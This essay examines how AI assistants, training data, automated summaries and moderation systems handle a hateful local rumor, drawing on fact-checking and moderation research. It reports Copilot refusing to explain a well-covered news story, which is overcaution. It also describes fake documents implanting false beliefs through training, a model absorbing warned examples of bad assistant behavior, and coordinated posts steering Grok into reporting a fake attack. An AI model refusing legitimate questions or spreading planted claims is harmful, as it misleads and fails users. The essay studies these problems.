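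The problem does seem to be uncommon in everyday use. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), an automated audit of five models, found much less Kremlin-aligned content than earlier small studies had suggested, especially in answers to ordinary questions about Ukraine. But one would expect a void around a rumor of vegetable thefts in one small town more than around a well-covered war.

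### Publishing a correction without promoting it

A newspaper could correct the rumor without spreading it much by publishing a short article about the gardens and keeping the article off its front page and social media. Most readers would find it by searching for the rumor, so N, the number of people newly reached, would be close to zero. An assistant would then find the gardeners' account beside the group's. Nobody seems to have tested this compromise on a hateful rumor, but a local newspaper would already have an established website that search engines index, which was the advantage that mattered most in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues.

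The article would have to mention the alleged thefts. A report on a good harvest, the kind of positive counterspeech Lepoutre favors, may not turn up in a search for thefts. Even if it did, an assistant could not learn from it whether anyone had stolen anything.

There is some evidence that publishing a correction changes chatbots' answers. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking several models about claims it was checking, just before and after publishing its articles. Every model that had treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real corrected its answer afterward, and corrected answers often cited Full Fact. But two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel. The trial also had no comparison group, so other outlets' corrections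 may have contributed to the changes.

A single good page may sometimes be enough for an AI assistant to rebut a false claim. The digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield told NPR about conspiracy theories whose only debunking was in Turkish. A chatbot found it and summarized it in English. But an assistant has to find the page first. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on claims from PolitiFact's archive. The models did well when the researchers supplied relevant fact-checks, but were unreliable when they had to search the web themselves.

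Filling a void is also not a lasting fix. The man who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015 wrote that searching for "black on white crime" had led him to a white supremacist website. Journalists then wrote about the phrase, which improved the search results, but white nationalists began promoting a different phrase. Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages doesn't work either, because new ones replace them unless somebody publishes something better.

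They also describe how a headline can undermine an accurate report. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, people online falsely blamed the left-wing movement Antifa. A Newsweek headline attributed the accusation to far-right media, but only in its last few words. Search pages cut the headline off after "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders", so the attribution did not appear.

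### Training on warnings

A model can also absorb a claim during training, and warnings attached to the claim may then fail in ways a human editor would not expect. In early 2024 a researcher at the University of Gothenburg uploaded two fake studies of an invented condition called bixonimania. The studies contained plain signs of fakery, including the sentence "this entire paper is made up", according to Mind Matters' *AI chatbots fronted a fake eye disease and told everyone about it*. Chatbots still described the disease as real, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*. The episode does not show whether the chatbots learned the claim in training or found it through a web search.

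Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues isolated the effect of training in their "Negation Neglect" experiments, published in May 2026. They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level programming textbook. For each claim, they generated varied documents that described it as true. They then added several sentences to the beginning and end of every document, warning that the story was false and that nobody should believe it.

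Next, they further trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for each claim. They asked each copy 50 questions about its claim, including some designed to detect whether it was only repeating the documents. The "belief rate" is the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
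| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings, supplied alongside the question | 15.3% |

The warnings made a difference of less than four percentage points. Reminders before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim did not help much either. Yet the model mostly rejected the claims when it was given the same documents while answering, so it could interpret the warnings. An assistant that searches the web works in roughly the same way, which suggests that a prominent warning on a web page helps an assistant that retrieves the page more than a model that trains on it.

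Slocum and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that disclaimers on training documents weakened only the most outlandish false beliefs. Mayne and colleagues later showed that the problem persists with much more extensive warnings and in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Other kinds of label also failed to prevent belief. When a smaller Qwen model was trained on documents that described a claim as fictional, or as having a 3% chance of being true, its rate of belief in the claim rose from 12% to more than 97%.

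The effect can extend from claims to behavior. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning that the model should not respond like that. The model picked up the bad behavior about as often as it did without the warnings, although some other models did not. They did not test slurs or propaganda, but the result gives developers a reason to be careful with collections of hateful posts that carry only a disapproving label.

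### Why "did not win" works better

Wording made a large difference. The researchers wrote new documents that denied a claim within the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". For the two claims they tested this way, the belief rates were 0% and 7%.

The 7% came from a claim about an invented man, Brennan Holloway, who the documents repeatedly said was not a dentist. In open conversation, the model denied that Holloway was a dentist, but it still tended to write "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. It had learned both the denial and an association between his name and the word.

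A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, which may help explain the difference. If a document opens with a warning and then describes Sheeran's victory for several paragraphs, the model gets a lot of practice writing that Sheeran won. If the document says that Sheeran did not win, the model practices writing the denial. This is only an intuition, and it does not explain why the model fails to connect the warning with the story below it.

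Mayne and colleagues think that training favors solutions in which the model treats the claim as true. They trained a model on heavily labeled documents claiming that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, along with 150 questions whose answers never affirmed the eruption. The model learned to predict the documents just as well as before while denying the claim in conversation, so it could treat the story as false. But when they removed the question-and-answer examples and continued training, the belief rate rose quickly. They do not know where this tendency comes from.

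Belief in the false claims fell when the documents also gave the true version of events, such as that the sprinter Noah Lyles had won the race, but it still averaged 39.9%. It was highest for the most plausible claims, which is discouraging for anyone correcting a believable local rumor. In an informal follow-up by another experimenter, a denial from a credible expert seemed to work better than a blunt warning, but the experimenter later attributed most of the difference to phrasing.

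### Fact-checks that seem to help

According to NPR, research by Wack and others suggests that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data. If models regularly ignored denials in that data, one would instead expect fact-checks to do little good or even to teach models the false claims.

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, which appears to be the study NPR describes, tested four models on 63 fabricated stories from eight influence operations. The models rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checking organization had debunked, compared with 76% of the others. They repeated disinformation in only 3% of all responses, but another 16% would have left a user unable to tell whether the story was true. Fact-checks therefore seem to help largely by replacing vague answers with clear rejections.

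The fact-checks may not account for the entire 17-point gap. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other reliable sources are also more likely to have covered. Models echoed the particular vocabulary of corrections published before their training data ended, which is the evidence that training is responsible. The preprint calls this analysis exploratory.

A controlled experiment supports the broader idea that published text can shape a model's answers through training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained an open model on Chinese state-coordinated media, and it then answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favorably. The experiment used favorable coverage rather than corrections, so it does not show how models learn from denials.

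### How both findings could be true

The simplest explanation for the difference between the two findings is that real fact-checks usually deny the claim in ordinary sentences and explain what actually happened, and rarely present a complete false story with a warning at the top. Mayne and colleagues found that denying the claim in ordinary sentences reduced belief far more than explaining what happened, though both helped. They did not test actual fact-checking articles.

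Other text on the same subject may also help. One critic pointed out that models know Harry Potter is fictional, although the novels never say so. A member of the team replied that many other documents describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films. The researcher also recalled an unpublished test that mixed equal numbers of documents supporting a claim and documents denying it within the sentence itself. For the more outlandish claims, the final belief rate was near zero.

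The stage of training could also matter. In the experiments, the team trained a finished model on a concentrated set of documents about one claim. During pretraining, the much longer first stage, a model encounters a rumor amid a huge amount of other text and might learn what warnings usually mean. The team tried a small version of this idea, with mixed or negative results, but nobody has reported a full test.

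It is also unclear whether the results for invented claims apply to real ones. In rough early tests, the team found cases of models repeating the conclusions of retracted scientific papers, even though the models could identify the papers as retracted when asked about them directly. This may be Negation Neglect outside the laboratory, or the models may have trained on copies of the papers from before the retraction, which carried no warning.

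### Writing a rebuttal that a model can learn from

The experiments suggest that people writing rebuttals should put the denial in the same sentence as the claim. The Dunmere newspaper could write "Immigrants have not stolen vegetables from the community gardens, and the gardeners report no thefts." It should avoid reprinting the group's whole post under a large "FALSE" stamp. A person can keep the stamp in mind while reading the text below it, and people in the reminder experiments did well when they saw a labeled falsehood just before the truth. But a model in training may learn mainly from the text below the stamp.

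This advice has almost no downside for human readers, but it goes well beyond the evidence. Researchers tested wording within the sentence on only two claims, by further training models on artificial documents. Nobody has changed the wording of published fact-checks and then measured whether commercial models answered differently a year later. Developers also filter their training data and correct models after training, which could outweigh anything a writer does.

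One article in a local newspaper is unlikely to noticeably affect a model's training. More realistically, it gives an AI assistant something to find besides the group's page when it searches. Wording may matter more for a large fact-checking organization, which can change one template and affect thousands of articles.

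## How AI summaries change inflammatory material

An assistant can find both the fringe group's page and the Dunmere newspaper's article and still write a misleading summary, even from accurate sources. The same can happen when a model summarizes a comment thread or a news alert.

Suppose the group's post about the gardens has 200 comments. Residents dispute the rumor in 110 of them, and several gardeners write that nothing is missing. Another 60 are about parking and the watering schedule. Of the rest, 29 repeat the accusation, and one reads, "Somebody should be waiting at the gate when they come on Saturday."

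A model might reduce this to "Dunmere residents are angry about immigrants stealing vegetables." That sentence reflects about 30 comments and leaves out the 110 that disagree. It also presents the thefts as fact and omits the threat.

### What the model keeps

A vivid accusation fits into one line more easily than a hundred mild objections, so it can displace everything else in a summary. Omissions can mislead even when every remaining detail is correct. BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) cites a ChatGPT answer that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to the answer's source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219. Omitting this made the share of events intensified look like 11%, when it was 86% of those investigated.

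In May and June 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran an audit in which 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters' journalists graded 2,709 answers and found that 14% had significant problems with missing context. In one case, Copilot drew on an article about a radio debate and gave only one side's view.

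Whom a story is about can also affect which details a model keeps. The nonprofit AI Forensics had the model behind Apple's automatic summaries condense 200 generated news stories for *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026). The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was White, 64% when Black, and over 80% when Hispanic or Asian. Someone who read many such summaries would see ethnicity mentioned more often with some groups' misdeeds than with others'.

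The model also invented associations between details. Across 900 ambiguous social scenarios, it did so 15% of the time, and 72% of those associations followed a stereotype. If one Dunmere comment mentioned a missing lettuce and another mentioned immigrant gardeners, such a model might connect the two. The small size of Apple's model, about 3 billion parameters, does not fully explain the problem, because a Google model a third as large invented associations in only 6% of cases.

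### How a claim becomes a fact

"The group claims that immigrants are stealing vegetables" is true, but it becomes false if a summary drops "the group claims that". In the broadcasters' audit, 6% of answers had significant problems separating opinion from fact. Copilot, for example, presented as fact the White House's explanation of how it had calculated tariffs, although several economists had refuted it.

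An assistant can also attribute a claim to the wrong source. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's Viktor Orbán, although SVT had only reported the criticism. In the Dunmere example, the same error would produce "According to the local newspaper, immigrants are stealing vegetables." This is worse than giving no source, because it lends the rumor the credibility of a newspaper that was trying to correct it.

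The audit's 6% figure is a better guide to how often assistants drop phrases like "the group claims" than its best-known result, that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. The figure for poor sourcing, the most common problem at 31% of answers, is also too broad because it includes missing links and links to irrelevant pages. Even 6% may be too high for current assistants. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems separating fact from opinion fell from 12% in December 2024 to 3% about six months later.

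Other qualifiers can disappear in the same way. Willison (2024) describes an Apple summary that shortened a New York Times headline about an international arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to "Netanyahu arrested". In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts. The odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in these summaries as in human-written ones.

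### Changes in tone and order

A summary can make language milder or harsher. During a refuse workers' strike in Birmingham, England, a union leader said members could not afford "savage pay cuts". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. Of the 1,053 answers in the audit that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with their accuracy. ChatGPT made the language harsher when it described Trump's tariff methods as "simplistic" and "flawed", citing a Belgian broadcaster that had used neither word.

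Abeer Alessa and colleagues reported in 2025 that models changed the sentiment of the text they were given in about 22% of cases. Neither that study nor the broadcasters' audit focused on hateful posts, so the rate for a thread like the one in Dunmere could be quite different.

Word order also matters because a phone may cut off the end of a line, as search pages did with Newsweek's Antifa headline. "Gardeners report no thefts after group accuses immigrants" is safer than "Immigrants accused of garden thefts, but gardeners report nothing missing". Wack told NPR that late warnings, like the one in Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers, are better than nothing, but doubted that they excuse a company whose chatbot has already repeated the falsehood several times.

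### Whether the cited pages support the summary

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested how faithfully the overviews reflect their sources. The researchers submitted 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, and Google displayed an overview for 7,583. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages the overview cited.

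| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims | Invented Dunmere equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | 84.6% | The overview and the page both report no thefts |
| Indirect or less specific support | 4.4% | The page reports no thefts, and the overview reports no tomato thefts |
| Conflicting information | 1.4% | One page reports thefts and another reports none |
| A contradiction | 2.7% | The overview reports thefts, and the page reports none |
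| No mention of the claim | 7.0% | The overview gives a date for thefts that no page mentions |

The last three rows add up to 11% of claims. Some of these claims may have been supported by cited posts on Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, which the researchers did not read. If those posts supported every claim they could have, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the 11% figure, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. Overviews about politics did better than average, with about 6% of claims unsupported. Google told NPR that overviews sometimes draw on multiple pages.

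More reliable sources might not solve the problem, since Xu and colleagues found that source quality had little to do with how faithfully the overviews represented the sources.

The 11% figure reflects whether the cited pages support the claims, not whether the claims are true. If an overview repeated the vegetable rumor and cited the group's page, the claim would count as fully supported. The method also looks for facts about the world and excludes statements about the sources, so it is poorly suited to detecting when an overview leaves out "the group claims". Someone who clicked through to the page might notice the omission, but fewer people now click through. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

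### Summaries nobody asked for

Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize the Dunmere thread probably knows what it is about, but someone who sees a summary in a phone notification may not, and can't easily ask for a better one. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* describes a summary that falsely told some readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive, had shot himself. It appeared next to the BBC's logo, although the BBC had reported no such thing. These readers had chosen to receive BBC alerts, and the summaries were optional, but none of them had asked about Mangione.

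Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025. They returned in a test version that summer, with a warning in the settings that summarizing might change a headline's meaning, according to AppleInsider. The finished iOS 26 brought them back for everyone, as 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports. Users can easily forget a warning in the settings by the time an alert arrives. Apple's system also summarizes messages and emails on hundreds of millions of devices, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, so it could condense a neighbor's angry message about immigrants as well as a news story.

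People can also manipulate summaries of trending stories by manipulating the posts they are based on. In April 2024, X promoted the headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles", which its chatbot Grok had written about an attack that had not happened. A Mashable article archived in the AI Incident Database found that the topic had apparently started trending after paying accounts repeatedly posted the same false text. Grok's summary turned those posts into what looked like a news report. Quartz reported that such summaries had replaced the ordinary trending section for paying users at the time, and found that Grok struggled with jokes and misinformation. The models have improved greatly since then, but a system that treats a burst of posts as news would still give the Dunmere group a reason to post the rumor many times.

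Comment summaries, which Facebook has placed under some posts, could do more good. Many people who see the group's post will miss the gardeners' replies because they never open the thread. A summary could show them that most people discussing the rumor dispute it. But if the model picked out the 29 hostile comments instead, the group would look far more popular than it is.

AI Overviews fall between requested and unrequested summaries. People choose to search, but Google does not let them turn the overviews off, while DuckDuckGo lets users turn off its version. If an overview mentioned thefts to someone searching for the gardens' opening hours, it could introduce that person to the rumor.

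The wording of a search also affects whether an overview appears. In the study by Xu and colleagues, Google displayed one for 73.4% of searches beginning with "why" but only 39.8% of those beginning with "did". "Why are immigrants stealing vegetables?" might be more likely to produce an overview than "Did immigrants steal vegetables?", even though the first question assumes the rumor is true. Google's caution about sensitive subjects could prevent an overview for either question, since overviews appeared for only 7.5% of searches about politics.

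The Dunmere formula shows why it matters whether readers asked about a rumor. Suppose a news app sends a summary of the thread to 20,000 phones, and 2,000 of the owners have already heard the rumor. If the summary presents the thefts as fact and one in twenty of the other 18,000 people believes it, the rumor gains 900 believers. If the summary includes a correction, the earlier values of c = 0.10 and h = 0.01 give 200 fewer believers among those who had heard the rumor and 180 more among those who had not, a net reduction of only 20. If the app sent the correction only to the 2,000 people who already knew the rumor, because they had asked about it, there would be 200 fewer believers and the rumor would reach nobody new.

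Experiments by Ecker and colleagues suggest that h may be about zero, in which case the corrected alert would do more good. But their participants saw the whole fact-check, and an alert without its correction is closer to the first case.

### When a summary is too polite

A summary can also mislead by making a text sound more reasonable than it is. Suppose the group publishes a manifesto that calls immigrants vermin and urges residents to drive them out of the gardens. A model might write that the group "has concerns about access to community gardens". Developers train models to avoid abusive language, and as a result a model may soften the abuse in a text it summarizes. In 2024 critics of US news coverage called a similar practice among journalists "sanewashing".

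A reporter who relied on the polite version might call the group for comment thinking it was a gardening association. A moderator who read it instead of the manifesto might miss a call for violence, and an immigrant family who read it would have no reason to take precautions. The summary could also help the group recruit, since people who oppose driving anyone out might support better access to the gardens.

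In an extreme case, the assistant may refuse to discuss the subject. During the broadcasters' audit, Copilot declined to explain the Frosta case, a major Norwegian news story about a doctor accused of abusing patients. The auditors suspected that the mention of abuse had triggered a safeguard. Refusals were rare, at 17 of 3,113 questions, but this one kept a user from learning about serious allegations that the press had covered thoroughly.

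A model can describe abuse honestly without repeating it. For example, the summary "The manifesto compares immigrants to vermin and urges residents to force them out" shows how extreme the text is without quoting its slogans.

### Three summaries of one thread

A model could summarize the 200 comments in at least three ways.

- **Verbatim quotation:** The group wrote, "Immigrants are robbing our gardens blind." One person replied, "Somebody should be waiting at the gate when they come on Saturday."
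- **Attributed paraphrase with a correction:** Gardeners report no thefts, despite a fringe group's claim that immigrants are stealing vegetables. Most people discussing the claim dispute it. One comment appears to threaten immigrants who visit on Saturday.
- **Omission with a note:** Residents discussed parking and the watering schedule at the community gardens. This summary leaves out hostile comments about immigrants.

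| | Researcher | Casual reader | Immigrant resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Gains the exact words but not how common they were | Meets the rumor without a correction | Can judge the threat but doesn't learn that most people objected |
| Paraphrase | Learns the balance of opinion but cannot study the wording | Meets the rumor along with the correction | Learns of the threat and the support but cannot judge the threat's wording |
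| Omission | Learns only that there is something to look for | Avoids the rumor, or gets no correction if they already knew it | Avoids the insult but gets no warning about Saturday |

The paraphrase is the best single choice for someone who has asked about the thread, especially if they can click to see the exact words. But it still depends on the model's judgment that the comment "appears to threaten" someone. A resident deciding whether to go to the gardens on Saturday needs to see the sentence itself, so the model should quote it to anyone who asks about safety.

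The note about omitted comments is more honest than leaving them out silently, but it may make some readers curious enough to open the thread. The app would do better not to summarize the thread in an alert sent to everyone in town. The threat should go to the platform's moderators, who can act on it before Saturday.

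## How moderation systems tell quotation from endorsement

Suppose the fringe group posts, "Immigrants are robbing our gardens blind." A gardener answers, "'Immigrants are robbing our gardens blind' is a lie, and nobody here has had anything stolen." A moderation system that reacts mainly to the words the two posts share will remove the correction along with the accusation. If the system instead ignores anything inside quotation marks, the group can evade removal by putting its next accusation in quotation marks.

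Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. People use words to say something in their own voice, and mention words when they refer to the words themselves or to what somebody else said. The group used the sentence about the gardens, and the gardener mentioned it.

People also mention claims they agree with. A supporter might write, "The group says immigrants are robbing us blind, and it's about time somebody said so." A moderation system therefore has to work out both whether a post repeats someone else's words and what the person posting thinks of them.

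### What a poster has to show

Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy lets people share slurs or someone else's speech to condemn or report on it, as long as their intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the post. This exemption is part of the ordinary rules, so reviewers can apply it without the special approval that a newsworthiness allowance requires. In an earlier version, Meta told people to "clearly indicate their intent", which sounds more like a duty to state it explicitly.

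Even under older rules, the Oversight Board held that users did not have to state their intention explicitly. In one case, three moderators separately judged that a post discussing derogatory terms was hate speech. The Board disagreed and suspected that Meta's guidance to moderators was insufficient. Meta was giving them instructions in English for reviewing posts in other languages.

The gardener who writes "is a lie" should qualify easily. A neighbor who posts a screenshot of the group's message with only the word "Unbelievable" might not, because a moderator might not know what the neighbor meant, even though the neighbor's friends would.

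Meta resolves doubt in the user's favor under a different rule, which the Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* examined in a case about a German post on immigrants. The rule applies only to posts that target more than half of a group, and under Meta's internal guidance, reviewers leave a post up if they cannot tell whether it does. Most of the Board wanted to require users to make clear that they mean only part of a group, for example by writing "some". Meta can therefore give a sweeping accusation the benefit of the doubt that it may deny to a slur quoted for an unclear purpose.

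Tone can matter as well as purpose. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes TikTok rules from 2023 that banned answering harassment with more harassment but exempted "non-harassing counter speech". A gardener who quoted the group harmlessly could still have lost that protection by calling its members vermin.

### How older systems treated quotations

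Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 16 organizations that deal with online hate for *HateCheck*, and heard that moderation systems flagged people who quoted abuse to call it out. The paper's 3,728 short test cases include 173 in which someone quotes a hateful statement to denounce it, as in "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." Another 141 refer to the hate without quoting a full statement, as in "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting."

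The researchers tested two research models based on Google's BERT and two commercial products. One product was Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity and similar qualities.

| System | Hateful cases caught | Quotations correctly judged harmless | References correctly judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| First BERT model | 75.5% | 26.6% | 29.1% |
| Second BERT model | 65.5% | 32.9% | 29.8% |
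| Perspective | 89.5% | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 79.8% | 79.4% |

Perspective detected the most hate speech, but it also mistakenly flagged the most posts denouncing hate speech. SiftNinja made fewer of these mistakes because it flagged very little overall.

Gligorić and colleagues tested whether confusion between use and mention causes such mistakes. They collected 1,826 pairs of posts, each with a hateful or false statement and a reply opposing it. Experts wrote the replies to hateful statements. The replies to misinformation, mostly about COVID-19 vaccines, came from social media users and recruited participants.

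The first task was to classify each post as using or mentioning harmful language. OpenAI's GPT-4, the most accurate of the three models tested, misclassified 20% of replies to hate and 23% of replies to misinformation as using it.

In the second task, which was closer to real moderation, the models had to label each post as hate speech or not, or as misinformation or not. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged 11.1% and 22.1%, respectively, and Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies to hate. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses in the first task, but only 4.5% of those it had recognized as mentions.

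GPT-4 flagged replies to misinformation more often when they contained quotation marks (25%, compared with 9.8% of other replies), although few replies had any. The researchers suspect that people quote directly when the original language is especially harsh. Strong disagreement seemed to help the models, which made fewer mistakes when a reply used words such as "lies" or "misleading".

Gligorić and colleagues then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction in its prompt. In one version, they explained use and mention and stated that mentioning harmful language does not make a post harmful. In another, they gave examples. In the fullest version, they did both and told the model to reason step by step, first deciding whether the post used or mentioned the language.

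| Prompt | Replies wrongly flagged as hate | Hate caught | Replies wrongly flagged as misinformation | Misinformation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 8.89% | 80.00% | 10.21% | 91.98% |
| Explanation only | 5.41% | 79.81% | 7.33% | 89.57% |
| Examples only | 5.02% | 79.81% | 5.28% | 86.09% |
| Both, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.55% | 77.61% | 4.18% | 89.57% |

The fullest prompt prevented more than four-fifths of the mistakes about replies to hate. With that prompt, GPT-4 caught only slightly less real hate, but GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 27% less misinformation.

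Every mention in these tests came from someone who opposed the claim, so the results do not show how the prompt would handle someone who quotes the group approvingly. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that their method might let through harmful posts that take the form of counterspeech.

### Models that read a written policy

Many newer moderation systems give a general-purpose model the platform's rules along with each post. *Classification is a RAG problem* describes a 2025 system that looks up the relevant parts of a hate speech policy and then checks the post against them. A company can change such a system's rules by editing a document, without retraining the model. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models also quoted the clause behind each decision, which would let a user who appealed see which rule the system had applied.

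More detailed rules do not always help. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) gave three open models with up to 8 billion parameters definitions of hate speech that varied in detail. The more detailed definitions sometimes reduced the amount of hate the models missed and sometimes mainly reduced false alarms, but the effect varied between models.

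Newer models do much better on HateCheck than the systems tested in 2020. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran HateCheck on four current models from Chinese companies (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026). The models averaged between 95% and 97% accuracy across hateful and harmless cases. The weakest of the four, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, correctly judged 146 of the 173 cases that quote hate speech to condemn it, compared with 27 for Perspective in 2020.

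MiniMax's explanations show that it had often recognized the quotation but applied a stricter rule than HateCheck's. In one explanation, it wrote that a post "repeats a derogatory phrase" even though the post presents the phrase as a quotation. A platform might be able to correct this by stating its own rule more clearly.

But models apply written rules unevenly. Wang and Song repeated part of the test with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, yet two models still missed hate against women more often than the same statements about other groups. It does not list immigration status, and one model, Hy4 Preview, missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught before. Its explanation was that the definition did not include immigrants. Similarly, a policy that exempted "condemning" hate but omitted "reporting"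 it might lead models to flag journalists' work.

A written exemption can also make a model more lenient toward posts the exemption doesn't cover. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested older systems on 300 posts containing slurs, which members of the targeted communities had classified as reclaimed or derogatory. Reclaimed slurs pose a similar problem to quotations, because the same word can be an attack or an expression of solidarity. The researchers added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's estimate of how likely a post was to break the rules fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed slurs, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model had not become better at telling the two apart.

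HateCheck's short, unambiguous sentences are also easier to classify than real posts. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) gave a model a detailed playbook for sorting posts into hateful, offensive and normal, with an exception for counterspeech. The playbook developed with Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 68% on a measure that weights the three categories equally. Sorting posts into three categories is harder than sorting them into two, so the score is not directly comparable with Wang and Song's.

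Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) adapted the tests to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese in *SEAHateCheck*, and found that models struggled with counterspeech in those languages too.

### When the rebuttal is itself abusive

Quotation may explain little of the hostility that automated tools find in counterspeech. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) examined replies to people whose first comment in one of 104 hateful Reddit groups contained hate speech. The automated tool Perspective scored the counterspeech as 88% more toxic than replies that were neither hateful nor counterspeech.

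The researchers knew of the findings by Gligorić and colleagues, so they checked whether quotations explained the counterspeech's high toxicity scores. They deleted block quotes and replaced common slurs with "person", but the average score barely changed. This suggests that most of the toxicity was the repliers' own, as in the reply "ok incel".

This check would have missed people who repeated a hateful phrase without formatting it as a quotation. Reddit also shows each reply beneath the comment it answers, so people there have less need to repeat what they are disputing than the gardener, who wrote a separate post. The researchers measured average toxicity, so they could not tell how many replies a moderation system would wrongly remove.

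Still, teaching a model about use and mention would not stop a platform from removing a reply for being insulting, though losing insulting replies may matter less. Hickey and colleagues found that newcomers who received counterspeech were about 2 percentage points less likely to post elsewhere in the group than similar newcomers who did not. The effect remained when they looked only at civil counterspeech, but the result for toxic counterspeech alone was too uncertain to show any effect.

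### Choosing a removal threshold

Moderation systems often score each post by how likely it is to break the rules, and remove posts that score above a threshold. In an invented example, users have flagged 10,000 posts, of which 500 are counterspeech and 9,500 are hateful.

| Remove posts scoring at least | Counterspeech wrongly removed | Hateful posts left up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 475 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 950 |
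| 0.9 | 25 | 2,850 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 saves 100 rebuttals from removal but leaves up 475 more hateful posts, or about five for each rebuttal. Raising it again to 0.9 saves only 75 more rebuttals and leaves up another 1,900 hateful posts, or about 25 for each. If the platform thinks removing a rebuttal is as bad as leaving up 10 hateful posts, 0.7 is the best of the three thresholds. If it considers the two mistakes equally bad, 0.5 is best.

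Overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the system makes 675 mistakes in 10,000 posts, an accuracy of about 93%. Removing every post, including all the rebuttals, would be 95% accurate.

If the rates that Gligorić and colleagues measured for GPT-4 applied to these posts, their fullest prompt would reduce wrongly removed rebuttals from about 44 to about 8. But it would also increase the hateful posts left up from 1,900 to about 2,127, or roughly six more for each rebuttal saved. Hateful posts outnumber rebuttals by 19 to one, so even a small drop in the share caught leaves many more of them up. In the Dunmere thread, where 110 comments dispute the rumor and 29 repeat it, leniency would leave up far fewer comments repeating the rumor for each rebuttal saved.

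A confidence threshold also works only if the system's confidence is lower when it is wrong. In Wang and Song's tests, MiniMax's reported confidence was at least 90% in 84% of its mistakes, so a higher threshold would have prevented few of them.

### Between removal and leaving a post up

A platform that is unsure about a post can limit its reach instead of removing it.

| Measure | What changes | View it serves best |
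|---|---|---|
| Warning screen | Readers must click to see the post | Reporting, because the exact words remain available |
| Lower ranking | The post appears further down in people's feeds | Silence, because fewer people come across it |
| No recommendation | The platform stops suggesting the post to people who don't follow the account | Silence for strangers, reporting for people who look for it |
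| Limit on sharing | Readers can see the post but cannot repost it | Silence, or rebuttal if people can still share it with a comment |

X's public-interest notice puts a warning screen over a post and limits how it is recommended and shared. Stopping recommendations fits the Dunmere formula particularly well, because it mostly reduces N, the number of people who would first learn of the rumor from the post. People who already follow the discussion can still see the post and answer it.

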